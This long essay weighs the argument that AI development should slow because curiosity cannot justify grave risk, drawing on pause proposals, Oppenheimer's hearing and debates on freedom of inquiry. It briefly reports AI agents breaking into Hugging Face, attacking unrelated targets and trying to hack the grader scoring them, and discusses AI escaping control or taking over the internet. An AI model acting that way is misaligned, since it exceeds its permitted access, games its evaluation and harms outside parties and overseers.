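# Whether AI development should be slowed because "to see if it can be done" is not a sufficient justification

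## What does the argument say, and what would make it sound?

Several companies now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can work on a task for a long time without human supervision, and they are trying to build far more capable ones. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think that later systems could escape human control and kill a very large number of people. Critics therefore argue that wanting to see whether such a system is possible does not entitle anyone to endanger everybody else, and that the companies should slow down.

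The argument is against the *curiosity justification*, the claim that wanting to find out whether something can be done is reason enough to do it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the evolutionary value of general intelligence, gives a recent academic version. It argues that this value is uncertain and may be negative, so anyone who sets out to build new general intelligences needs a justification beyond "we can, therefore we should."

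Written out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. The wish to see whether something can be done does not by itself justify putting others at grave risk.
2. AI development puts others at grave risk.
3. No other reason for the present speed of development is good enough.
4. Slowing is feasible and would lower the risk.

Therefore developers should slow down. (There is also an unstated principle in the background, that it is wrong to put others at grave risk without a good enough reason. Without it, premises 1 and 3 would show only that the developers reason badly.)

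### What premise 1 leaves open

Premise 1 is easy to accept, but very little follows from it. A chemist might start making a toxic compound just to see whether the synthesis works, then learn halfway through that the compound cures a common fatal disease. Curiosity still would not justify exposing the neighbors to the fumes, but the cure might. Denying that one reason is sufficient leaves open whether other reasons are, and a project that began out of curiosity can gain good reasons later or have had them from the start.

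The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is hard to establish because it covers every other reason anyone might offer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, offers several reasons other than curiosity in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and that refusing to build it might leave it to authoritarian powers. A critic can answer that a given reason is false or too weak to outweigh the risk. Less obviously, a reason may justify having AI at some point without justifying the present speed. Amodei holds all of these reasons and still wants a slower pace. Defending the present speed takes more than showing that AI will do a lot of good. It requires a reason against delay, such as that patients die while a cure is late, or that a country that slows alone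 may lose its lead.

### Motives, reasons and the burden of proof

People who complain that AI researchers build things just to see if they can may mean quite different things by it.

The argument may be about the motives of the people who do the work. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the researcher Katja Grace, discusses why people worried about AI had so rarely considered slowing it. One reason it gives is that working out how to create new minds from mathematics is a deep intellectual project "which feels right to take part in." Grace was reporting impressions from conversations in one community, so this is weak evidence about the industry. Even good evidence about motives would do little to show whether the work is justified, since a surgeon who operates for glory may still be right to operate.

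Or they may be asking whether any reason, whoever offers it, would justify the work. The four premises express this version of the complaint, which does not depend on researchers' motives. Curiosity can be one of the reasons people openly defend. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) grants that AI is dangerous to humanity but opposes forgoing it. It argues that human dignity requires people to reduce their ignorance of the nature of existence, that they need AI to do so, and that humanity will, it is hoped, discover how to avoid the dangers. This is a more ambitious curiosity than wanting to see whether the machine works, because it concerns what people could learn with it. A critic could take it seriously while dismissing idle curiosity.

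The complaint may also concern the burden of proof. If nobody knows whether AI development puts others at grave risk, development continues if critics have to prove the danger but stops if developers have to prove safety. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* relies on the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form holds that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions. Grace noticed that in practice the burden tends to fall on those who want to slow AI, because arguing for that feels like obstructing someone else's project and so can seem to need more proof than continuing one's own.

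Putting the burden of proof on developers makes the argument easier to win, because premises 2 and 3 weaken to "nobody has shown that this is safe" and "nobody has shown that the speed is worth it." But the precautionary principle does not obviously favor one side. A death from a disease that AI might have cured is also irreversible, so somebody still has to compare the losses from AI with the losses from delay.

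### The risk in premise 2

A *frontier developer* is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) described those two companies as leading the field in September 2026. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries about later, more capable agents with the same disposition,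 which he thinks could within six to twelve months be capable of taking over the entire internet.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. It matters to premise 2 because it shortens the time between an incident like that one and something much worse. Amodei reports that it is the main reason AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, and that it could develop faster than people's ability to understand and control what they build.

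Finally, *expected deaths* are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, its expected deaths would be 8,000, so a very unlikely disaster can still count as a grave risk. The measure is crude, because an accident certain to kill 8,000 people has the same expected deaths, though many people would regard the two as very different. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

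Some of the builders accept premise 2. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told NPR that the systems are rapidly getting faster and that nobody yet knows how to control them safely. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

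The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport thinks this is mostly fantasy. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, that enlarging today's language models will not produce one, and that recursive self-improvement is a futurist trope from the 1960s that lets people skip the technical details. Developers' own experience counts against him on self-improvement, since AI already does a growing part of the work of building the next models. He may still be right that this process will not end in superintelligence. But Premise 2 does not depend on superintelligence. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would require only more capable versions of today's agents, and Newport agrees, in his title, that chasing superintelligence can do harm. If his objection holds, the risk is smaller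 than human extinction, and the argument supports less slowing.

### What counts as slowing down

Premise 4 may be true of one way of slowing and false of another. Grace uses "slowing down" for several things: making less progress in general, for example because funding declines; moving people and money away from the work that leads most directly to danger; or halting particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

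Most public proposals take one of three forms. A *pause* is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research or training. A *moratorium* is an agreed or legally imposed stop that lasts until stated conditions are met, so it may never end. *Pacing* is slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The difference matters to the people involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph argued for going slower. So he rejects premise 4 for a pause but accepts it for pacing.

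A feasible proposal can also fail to lower the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post from October 2023, describes a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was or whether it would make things better or worse. One of their worries was "compute overhang." Chips keep improving while training is stopped, so when the pause ends, companies can jump straight to a much more powerful model instead of building intermediate ones and finding the faults along the way. If that is right, a short pause replaces gradual progress with sudden progress and may do more harm than good.

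The timing of a slowdown also matters. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to deceive or cheat much and so gave safety researchers little to study. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026, he writes, give researchers plenty to study. This view is convenient for the head of a company that a pause in 2023 would have held back, but it rests on a sound premise, that extra time lowers the risk only if there is something useful to do with it.

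### Public calls to slow down since 2023

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs would work with independent experts to develop shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk.

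This request was narrower than many people thought. The Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was addressing a very small pool of developers, and that other AI research and the products already on the market could continue. But the Institute set a strict burden of proof. Developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and the shared rules should make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," the standard for a criminal conviction.

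No pause followed. The labs largely ignored the letter, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei and OpenAI head Sam Altman had not signed it, and AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender opposed it because they thought it neglected the present misuse of AI in favor of hypothetical threats. Many participants in the debate that Astral Codex Ten described had signed the letter, but the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway.

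In October 2025 the Institute tried again, this time without a fixed period. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in." More than 800 people had signed by the launch, according to Axios, and the Institute later counted 71,390 signatures. By the definition above this is a moratorium, but Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026) collected his comment for the Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

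The demand for scientific consensus puts the burden of proof on developers. The demand for public buy-in makes consent necessary, so without it the prohibition would stay in force even if every expert thought superintelligence safe. Neither condition concerns researchers' motives. The Institute did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Its evidence on public opinion was a US poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, and only 5 percent supported the unregulated development then under way. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded in Hardin's release that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because the other 95 percent includes anyone with no opinion.

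In February 2026 Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that governments should negotiate an international prohibition, as they had for chemical weapons. The next large appeal came in July 2026 from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier," Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. On September 12 Amodei published his own call for pacing, and The Business Times reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed its general direction.

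## Do people build AI to see if it can be done?

Critics who suspect AI researchers of acting from curiosity like to quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said in 1954, and you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was mainly explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, which he had earlier advised the government not to rush to build. Out of context the remark sounds like a confession about the atomic bomb, but he applied it to that bomb only in passing.

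### What Oppenheimer was explaining

Oppenheimer was defending himself at the time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons program, suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing the next spring, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. The Secretary of Energy vacated the decision in 2022. One complaint against him was that he had hindered the development of the hydrogen bomb.

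That complaint went back to October 1949, a few weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test. The commission asked its scientific advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start a crash program for a hydrogen bomb, and the committee advised against it. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints his testimony, in which he insisted that feasibility had not been the problem. The committee gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon, but its members did not want the weapon to exist. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." Oppenheimer signed a separate, less sweeping statement, but Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recorded that he admitted under questioning that it included the view that a super bomb "should never be produced."

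In 1951 the physicist Edward Teller came up with a new design for the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, testified that he gathered everyone who might contribute for two days at Princeton. By the end, he said, the whole room was enthusiastic, and Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled." Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant for which it had no budget. The bomb went off in the Pacific in November 1952.

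Oppenheimer made the remark about technical sweetness while explaining this change. He said he could not well imagine that the committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what physicists knew by early 1951. Three days later Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, asked whether his worries had grown as the bomb became more feasible. Oppenheimer answered that the opposite was true. He said the old design was "a tortured thing," so one could argue against wanting the bomb at all, but the new one was so sweet that only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with it remained.

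This is odd if the objection in 1949 was a moral one. A better design does not make an evil weapon less evil, and it brings the weapon closer. There is a more charitable explanation, which is that a bomb the Americans could build easily was one the Soviets could probably build too, so that American restraint would achieve less. Oppenheimer did say that the 1949 advice had rested partly on the hope that the Soviets would be less likely to try if the United States held back, and that he now thought stopping them had probably been beyond American power. But when Gray asked about the change, Oppenheimer talked about the quality of the design. (He also had a motive to stress how readily he had accepted the bomb, given what his accusers were saying.)

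The president had announced in early 1950 that the United States would try to build the bomb, so the sweet design was not the reason for that decision either. Oppenheimer testified that his committee never mentioned the moral issues again after its 1949 report. So the committee had dropped the moral argument before the physics became attractive, at least partly because the president had settled the matter.

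Oppenheimer told the hearing that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. John Lansdale, a security officer on the wartime project, testified that its makers believed Germany was far ahead and that whichever nation got the bomb first would win the war. Curiosity therefore cannot have been their only motive. Germany's surrender ended that fear, but Oppenheimer said the work then sped up because he and his colleagues wanted the bomb ready before the rest of the war was over.

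### The technological imperative

Oppenheimer was describing himself and some colleagues. Other writers have turned the same thought into a general law, often called the *technological imperative*. It can mean that people will build whatever they can or, very differently, that they ought to.

People often credit the physicist Dennis Gabor with the prediction that whatever can be made will be made. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes a more careful version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who conjectures that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that research and development don't stop. This can't be used to argue against stopping, because it assumes that research continues, which is the point in dispute. The conjecture also doesn't specify how quickly these capabilities will arrive, so someone could accept it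 and still want superintelligence to take another hundred years.

The history of the steam engine is evidence against even the looser prediction. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive one in the ancient world, but the political theorist Langdon Winner points out in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that it never became more than an interesting toy, because nobody at the time had much use for it. Curiosity was enough to produce the device, but building railways required economic demand for them.

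The planner Hasan Ozbekhan did not defend the claim that people *ought* to build whatever they can, although he gave his essay *The Triumph of Technology* (1967) the subtitle "'Can' Implies 'Ought.'" The subtitle reverses a familiar principle in ethics, that "ought" implies "can," so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan described his title as almost a riddle. He wanted planners to establish their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them, which is the reverse of the order that Oppenheimer described. Hardly anyone would defend the subtitle as a rule, since it would oblige chemists to make every poison they know how to make.

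Winner uses "technological imperative" in a more mundane sense, to mean that a technology works only if people supply what it needs. A society that has chosen to rely on cars must also provide roads, fuel and repair shops. Similarly, a company that has decided to train much larger AI models needs data centers and electricity, then enough customers to pay for them. By that time it has strong reasons to carry on, even if everyone there has lost interest in the original scientific question. This seems a better explanation of why AI development is hard to stop than an irresistible urge to know.

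Belief in the prediction can still matter, whether or not it is true. In a 2023 New York Times profile, Sam Altman of OpenAI paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has real consequences. A developer who thinks a system will be built whatever anyone decides has little reason to ask whether it should be.

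### What researchers say about their own motives

In 2015 The New Yorker reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, said he could give the usual arguments for his research, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. For years he paraphrased Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but he had stopped by 2023, when he left Google and spoke to the New York Times about the dangers of AI.

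Geoffrey Hinton's answer in 2015 distinguished his motive for doing the work from a justification for it, two things that complaints about curiosity tend to confuse. He knew the usual arguments and could have recited them, but he admitted that he did the work because discovery was sweet. He didn't claim that this made the work all right.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports that Hinton thinks short-term profits drive the companies' owners, while researchers are driven by curiosity about "little goals," such as how to make a computer recognize things in images or generate convincing videos. In his view, researchers do not start by asking what the future of humanity is going to be.

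If Hinton is right, the usual picture of the curious AI researcher is wrong in an important way, because researchers may never have asked themselves whether they wanted to see a superintelligence. Oppenheimer and his colleagues could see the whole weapon when they found it "technically sweet." The AI researchers each solved a problem that was interesting and mostly harmless by itself, and the solutions added up to something nobody had decided to build. Winner noticed much the same thing in the 1970s, when he wrote that people who work on the computing capacity of machines are seldom interested in the full range of possible uses. Such researchers are not reckless in the way that someone who knowingly gambles with the world for the thrill of it would be. But that is not very reassuring, because nobody whose job is to improve image recognition has to think about what all the work adds up to.

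This is thin evidence about the industry as a whole. Hinton began his research long before the present AI companies existed. He now warns the public about the technology, putting the chance that it wipes out humanity once superintelligence exists at 10 to 20 percent, and these views may affect how he remembers his reasons. Thousands of people now work at frontier developers, and some must be there for the salary or because that is where the jobs are. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for some responsible practice that it was known for, although he has an interest in saying so. The more than 1,000 employees who asked in July 2026 for ways to pace frontier AI development also fit Oppenheimer's description badly, because they were arguing about what to do before the technical success had arrived.

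### The reasons developers give

Curiosity hardly figures in Amodei's account of his career. He started as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up that work. He says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. People tidy up their life stories, but a wish to cure disease explains his change of field better than curiosity about machines would.

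By 2016 Amodei was also working on AI's risks, and he calls the question of whether to work in the field at all haunting. His answer was that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks a careful company can make the technology safer than it would otherwise be, which gives him a reason to build AI besides the cures, the growth and the fear of authoritarian states. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top." When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

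The case for a careful company to build AI is unusual because it depends on AI being dangerous. If AI were harmless, there would be no need for a careful company to build it, and if nobody else were building it, the safest course might be to leave it alone. Amodei concedes that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, its lead also speeds up the whole field.

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. DeepMind, now part of Google, for years described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. This resembles the order Oppenheimer described, with technical success first and the uses afterward, though DeepMind's plan included the uses from the start. The clearest case of curiosity as an official purpose is xAI, which Elon Musk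 launched in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe.

Money is also a motive. Hinton thinks it is what drives the owners, and Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom on safety. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. That may be true, but no company can train frontier models for long without investors and customers, and most of them are not paying to see if it can be done.

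It is hard to tell from outside which of these reasons motivates a company, since it is easy to make a public statement. One test is to ask what would make the company change course. Somebody who builds AI to cure disease should slow down if that made the cures more likely to arrive safely, a reason that doesn't apply to somebody who builds it for the pleasure of discovery. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, as one would expect from a person with a purpose beyond the building itself. His statement would be more convincing if he had said what evidence would change the company's mind, and who outside the company could tell that it had arrived. Oppenheimer does badly on the same test because, by his own account, an objection that did not rest on feasibility gave way when the bomb became feasible.

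### What follows from a motive

A vain surgeon can still be right to operate, and people with good motives can still act wrongly. A doctor who gives patients an untested drug out of pity is acting kindly, but may still be wrong to give it if the drug is more likely to kill than to cure or if the patients never agreed to take it. Amodei's family history makes it easy to believe that he wants cures, but how much risk other people should bear for them is a separate question.

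Motives also matter because they help predict how people will behave and how far to trust what they report. Someone who finds a problem irresistible, or whose fortune depends on solving it, may be slow to notice the dangers of solving it. Even someone with a purer motive, such as longing for a cure, can talk himself into a low estimate of the danger. In all these cases it would be sensible to have somebody else check the risk estimates.

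Oppenheimer's habit of building first and arguing later is a separate problem, and AI makes it worse. A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to drop it, so there is some time for argument after the technical success. There is less than one might hope. Oppenheimer told Gray that there was a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing to use it, "but in fact we have not made it." An AI agent acts as soon as its developers run it. Nobody decided to use the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a weapon, so there was no such decision to debate. If a much more capable system behaved like that, people would need to have argued about what to do with it before anyone switched it on.

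The complaint that people build AI out of curiosity fits some of the work quite well. If Hinton is a fair guide, it describes how many researchers choose their problems. It also describes the early decades of the field, when there was little money in neural networks and people worked on them because they found them interesting. It fits much less well the decisions that now set the pace, such as how much to spend on data centers and how soon to train the next model. Executives and investors make those decisions with profits, rivals and promised cures in mind, and most of the spending would probably continue even if nobody in the industry were curious.

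A critic can concede this and keep most of the argument. Profit is no better than curiosity as a reason for endangering people, and many would think it worse, since a researcher's discoveries may at least become available to everyone. But the critic has to address the reasons companies give. If told that "we wanted to see if we could" is no excuse, a company can reply that it never offered that excuse and is trying to cure cancer.

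## How much is curiosity worth as a reason for research?

Scientists and philosophers have long defended curiosity as a reason for research, though companies may not offer it as theirs. The arguments for it are better than the phrase "to see if it can be done" makes them sound.

### The case for curiosity

In the 1980s American physicists asked for public money to build the superconducting supercollider, a machine to collide particles at higher energies than anyone had reached, though it promised no cure or product. *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Philip Kitcher's book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), describes how people he calls the "scientific faithful" defend such projects by arguing that a clearer picture of what matter consists of is worth having for its own sake, like knowing how the Earth formed. Kitcher has doubts about the faithful, but it is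 hard to deny that most people would be a little sorry to hear that nobody would ever find out how life began, even if the answer had no use.

Curiosity has also led to very useful inventions. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Abraham Flexner (1939) recalled telling George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, that Guglielmo Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible." Eastman, who planned to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects, considered Marconi the most useful scientist in the world. James Clerk Maxwell had done the theoretical work in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither man thought about practical use, and Marconi supplied only the last technical detail. If this is right, funding only useful projects would not have produced radio any sooner, because in 1865 nobody who wanted to send messages without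 wires would have known to ask for Maxwell's equations.

Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, picked successful examples. He admitted that free inquiry would waste "some precious dollars" and set loose "some harmless cranks," but he thought these drawbacks trivial compared with the gains from bacteriology alone. He was probably right as far as money goes.

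Flexner did not, however, weigh the dangers of curiosity against its benefits. In the same essay he celebrated the physicists who had released the energy in the atom out of sheer curiosity, and about six years later an atomic bomb used that energy to destroy Hiroshima. He discussed explosives and poison gas, but held scientists no more to blame for their military use than for an earthquake or a flood. That is fair to a chemist who could not have foreseen the use, but less fair to the victims if he could. And if the benefits of curiosity are as unpredictable as Flexner believed, some of the harms must be too.

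The case for curiosity is also partly political. Flexner was writing while Germany and Italy were turning their universities into tools of the state, and he remarked that his institute owed Albert Einstein to Hitler. A government that can forbid harmful questions may also forbid questions it merely dislikes. John Stuart Mill's defense of free speech in *On Liberty* (1859) seems to apply to research too, since research is one of the main ways of challenging beliefs. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion may be silencing a true one, and that even true beliefs turn into prejudices when nobody may challenge them.

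International law gives research some protection. In Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), states recognize everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research." The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2020), which monitors the treaty, lists respect for this freedom among states' obligations, alongside developing and spreading science. But Article 4 lets states limit the covenant's rights by law to promote the general welfare, and the United States, home to several frontier developers, has signed but not ratified the treaty. Article 15 would therefore give a company little defense against a safety law.

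### Thought and experiment

Stephen Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, disposed of the idea that freedom of inquiry has no limits. However sincerely a researcher wants to know what massive doses of bomb-grade plutonium do to preschool children, he may not find out. Stich concluded that free inquiry is a qualified right, which must sometimes yield to other rights. (He also noticed that defenders of the research he was writing about rarely claimed an unlimited right. Their opponents attributed the claim to them and then refuted it, much as some critics of AI companies do with the curiosity justification.)

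Stich's example leaves open where the limits are. The philosopher Hans Jonas suggested an answer in his essay *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest* (1976). He argued that people should be free to think what they like because thinking about a thing changes neither the thing nor anybody else. This reasoning suited an older idea of science as contemplation, but modern science relies on experiment, and an experimenter has to do something to the world to learn from it. Thought may therefore be free without limit, but an experiment is subject to law and morality like any other act, whatever the experimenter hopes to learn.

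Philip Handler, a biochemist who led the US National Academy of Sciences, rejected this division when he objected to the regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different organisms. He wrote that for scientists, experimental research is "an inseparable aspect of free scientific inquiry," and he thought that some advocates of regulation wanted to suppress the ideas it might produce.

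Handler was right that a biologist who may not do experiments is hardly free to do biology, but that does not make every experiment permissible, since the plutonium experiment is also inseparable from the inquiry it serves. His suspicion about motives is a better point, because a government that fears an idea can forbid the experiments behind it and claim to be protecting the public. One safeguard would be to make regulators name the harm the experiment itself might do, apart from anything people might come to believe because of it.

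Jonas's conclusion is also milder than it may sound, because most acts, including most experiments, are harmless. Galileo was acting on the world when he rolled balls down a slope, but no bystander had reason to mind. Scientists won their freedom when their work did other people very little harm. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer pointed out in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* that full freedom was easy to champion when knowledge was scant and "technology feeble."

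Jonas's claim that thought may be free without limit also has a difficulty, although it sounds like the safest part of his position. Kitcher imagines research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. The knowledge itself would be dangerous, because anyone with a kitchen could use it. Jonas could reply that working out the recipe harms nobody and that publishing it is an act. That seems right, but it means that the freedom he gives to thought doesn't extend to some acts of communication.

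### When free inquiry harms people

Kitcher's own argument against unlimited inquiry concerns research that does harm by changing what people believe. He has in mind studies of whether some disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some desirable role:

1. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful reader would give the claim of inferiority a probability of about 0.5.
2. Because of existing prejudice, most people will treat the same evidence as making the claim nearly certain.
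3. If the claim becomes widely believed, the group will be worse off, for example because governments withdraw social programs. If the evidence goes the other way, the group will gain little.
4. So the research can be expected to harm people who are already worse off than others, and nobody should undertake research like that.

Kitcher denies that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo or Darwin. The prejudices of their time were against their conclusions, he says, so the second step fails for them. To address the worry that allowing any exceptions to free inquiry will lead society to lose valuable research, he would make exceptions only in clear cases. He also considers a duty to seek the truth, but finds it more controversial than the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly.

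He also reads Mill as mainly defending people's freedom to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. On this reading, the opinions that mattered were those on which people build their lives. Extending that freedom to investigating anything at all requires a further argument. Research that takes away some people's confidence to plan their lives may even reduce the freedom that Mill cared about.

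*Two Millian Arguments* suggests instead that open critical dialogue, as the philosopher Helen Longino describes it, could deal with the problem without restricting inquiry. That would work if criticism could correct the bias in the second step, but on Kitcher's reading of the history, each discredited theory of natural inequality has soon had a successor. Aikin and Talisse also find Kitcher's proposal inadequate, and stress that effective science needs long-term commitments of people and money. That need is a good reason to judge a project before it starts, but it does little to justify continuing one after the danger has become clear.

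Kitcher argues that some research is wrong, but he does not conclude that governments should ban it. If they banned research into racial differences in intelligence, he expects that many people would infer that everyone knew what the result would be, and the ban would strengthen racial prejudice. He expects withdrawing public funds to have the same effect. He also has little faith in scientists' consciences, because the people attracted to such research are the ones most likely to misjudge the evidence.

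AI would cause harm in a different way from the research in Kitcher's example. An AI system that escapes human control can hurt people whatever they believe about it, so the risk does not depend on prejudice, and open debate would not stop the system once it had escaped. Kitcher's specific reason for expecting a ban to backfire doesn't apply either, because nobody would take a ban on training very large models as proof of an embarrassing truth about human beings. A ban on AI might still backfire in other ways, for instance by moving the work somewhere with weaker precautions. Kitcher's more general point also still applies, since showing that some research is wrong does not show that a ban would improve matters.

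### From a theorem to a released model

Jonas's standard allows a mathematician to prove any theorem she likes about how neural networks learn, because proving a theorem is thinking. Publishing it is an act, but free speech protects that act, and a disaster would usually also require a large data center and many decisions by other people. An exception would be the AI equivalent of Kitcher's recipe, a method so simple and cheap that anyone could use it to make a dangerous system at home. *Ought Research to be Unrestricted? (1981)* offers a useful compromise for such cases. It separates scientists' freedom to share results with one another from their freedom to share them with the public, and only the first is necessary for research to progress.

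Some theorists will say that what others do with their results is none of their business. Kitcher would accept this only if they can justify ignoring the applications, for instance because nobody could foresee any. By this test, an image recognition researcher in the 1990s was probably justified in ignoring applications, but a researcher at a frontier developer in 2026 is not, because her employer will put a useful result into the next model within months.

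Training a large model is an experiment in Jonas's sense. Developers cannot deduce from theory everything a model will be able to do, so they train it and look, and Handler would be right to say that stopping them stops a kind of inquiry. The important question here is whether the effects stay inside the laboratory. A model that only predicts text on a sealed computer affects outsiders about as much as Galileo's rolling balls did. But developers also train and test models as agents, which can act on other people's computers if something goes wrong. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a task scored by a grader, which sounds more like a test than a job for a customer, yet an outside company bore the consequences.

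Releasing a model to the public is even further from thought. A company may learn a great deal from how millions of people use its product, but those people and everyone around them become part of an experiment that most of them never agreed to. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy and the company can't take it back.

The special protection of inquiry therefore ends when the experiment begins, well before release. A developer who trains a powerful model must then, like anyone else, justify the risk to outsiders by showing that it is small or that the reasons for taking it are good enough. Curiosity is one of those reasons, but it still has to be weighed against the risk. Many scientists would extend that protection further. In interviews reported in *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia*,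 a number of academics said that safety concerns should not constrain research too much, and one said that a researcher looking for new molecules should be "free to explore and propose." Jonas could accept the freedom to propose, but how much exploring he could accept would depend on what the molecules might do if they got out.

### Why timing matters

In 1993 Congress canceled the supercollider, which physicists would have used to look for the Higgs boson. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found the particle in 2012. Those who had hoped for an answer around the turn of the century had to wait a decade or so longer, and some of them died without it. But the delay did not prevent the discovery. Flexner gives an older example, though he does not draw this lesson from it. Carl Friedrich Gauss, he says, did not dare to publish his non-Euclidean geometry for a quarter of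 a century, and it was still indispensable to the theory of relativity.

Some things can only be observed at certain times. An astronomer who missed Venus crossing the face of the sun in 2012, for example, will have no other chance to see it until 2117. But whether people can build a superintelligence will have the same answer in fifty years, so waiting to find out loses only the value of knowing sooner. Finding out too early could cause a catastrophe that can't be undone.

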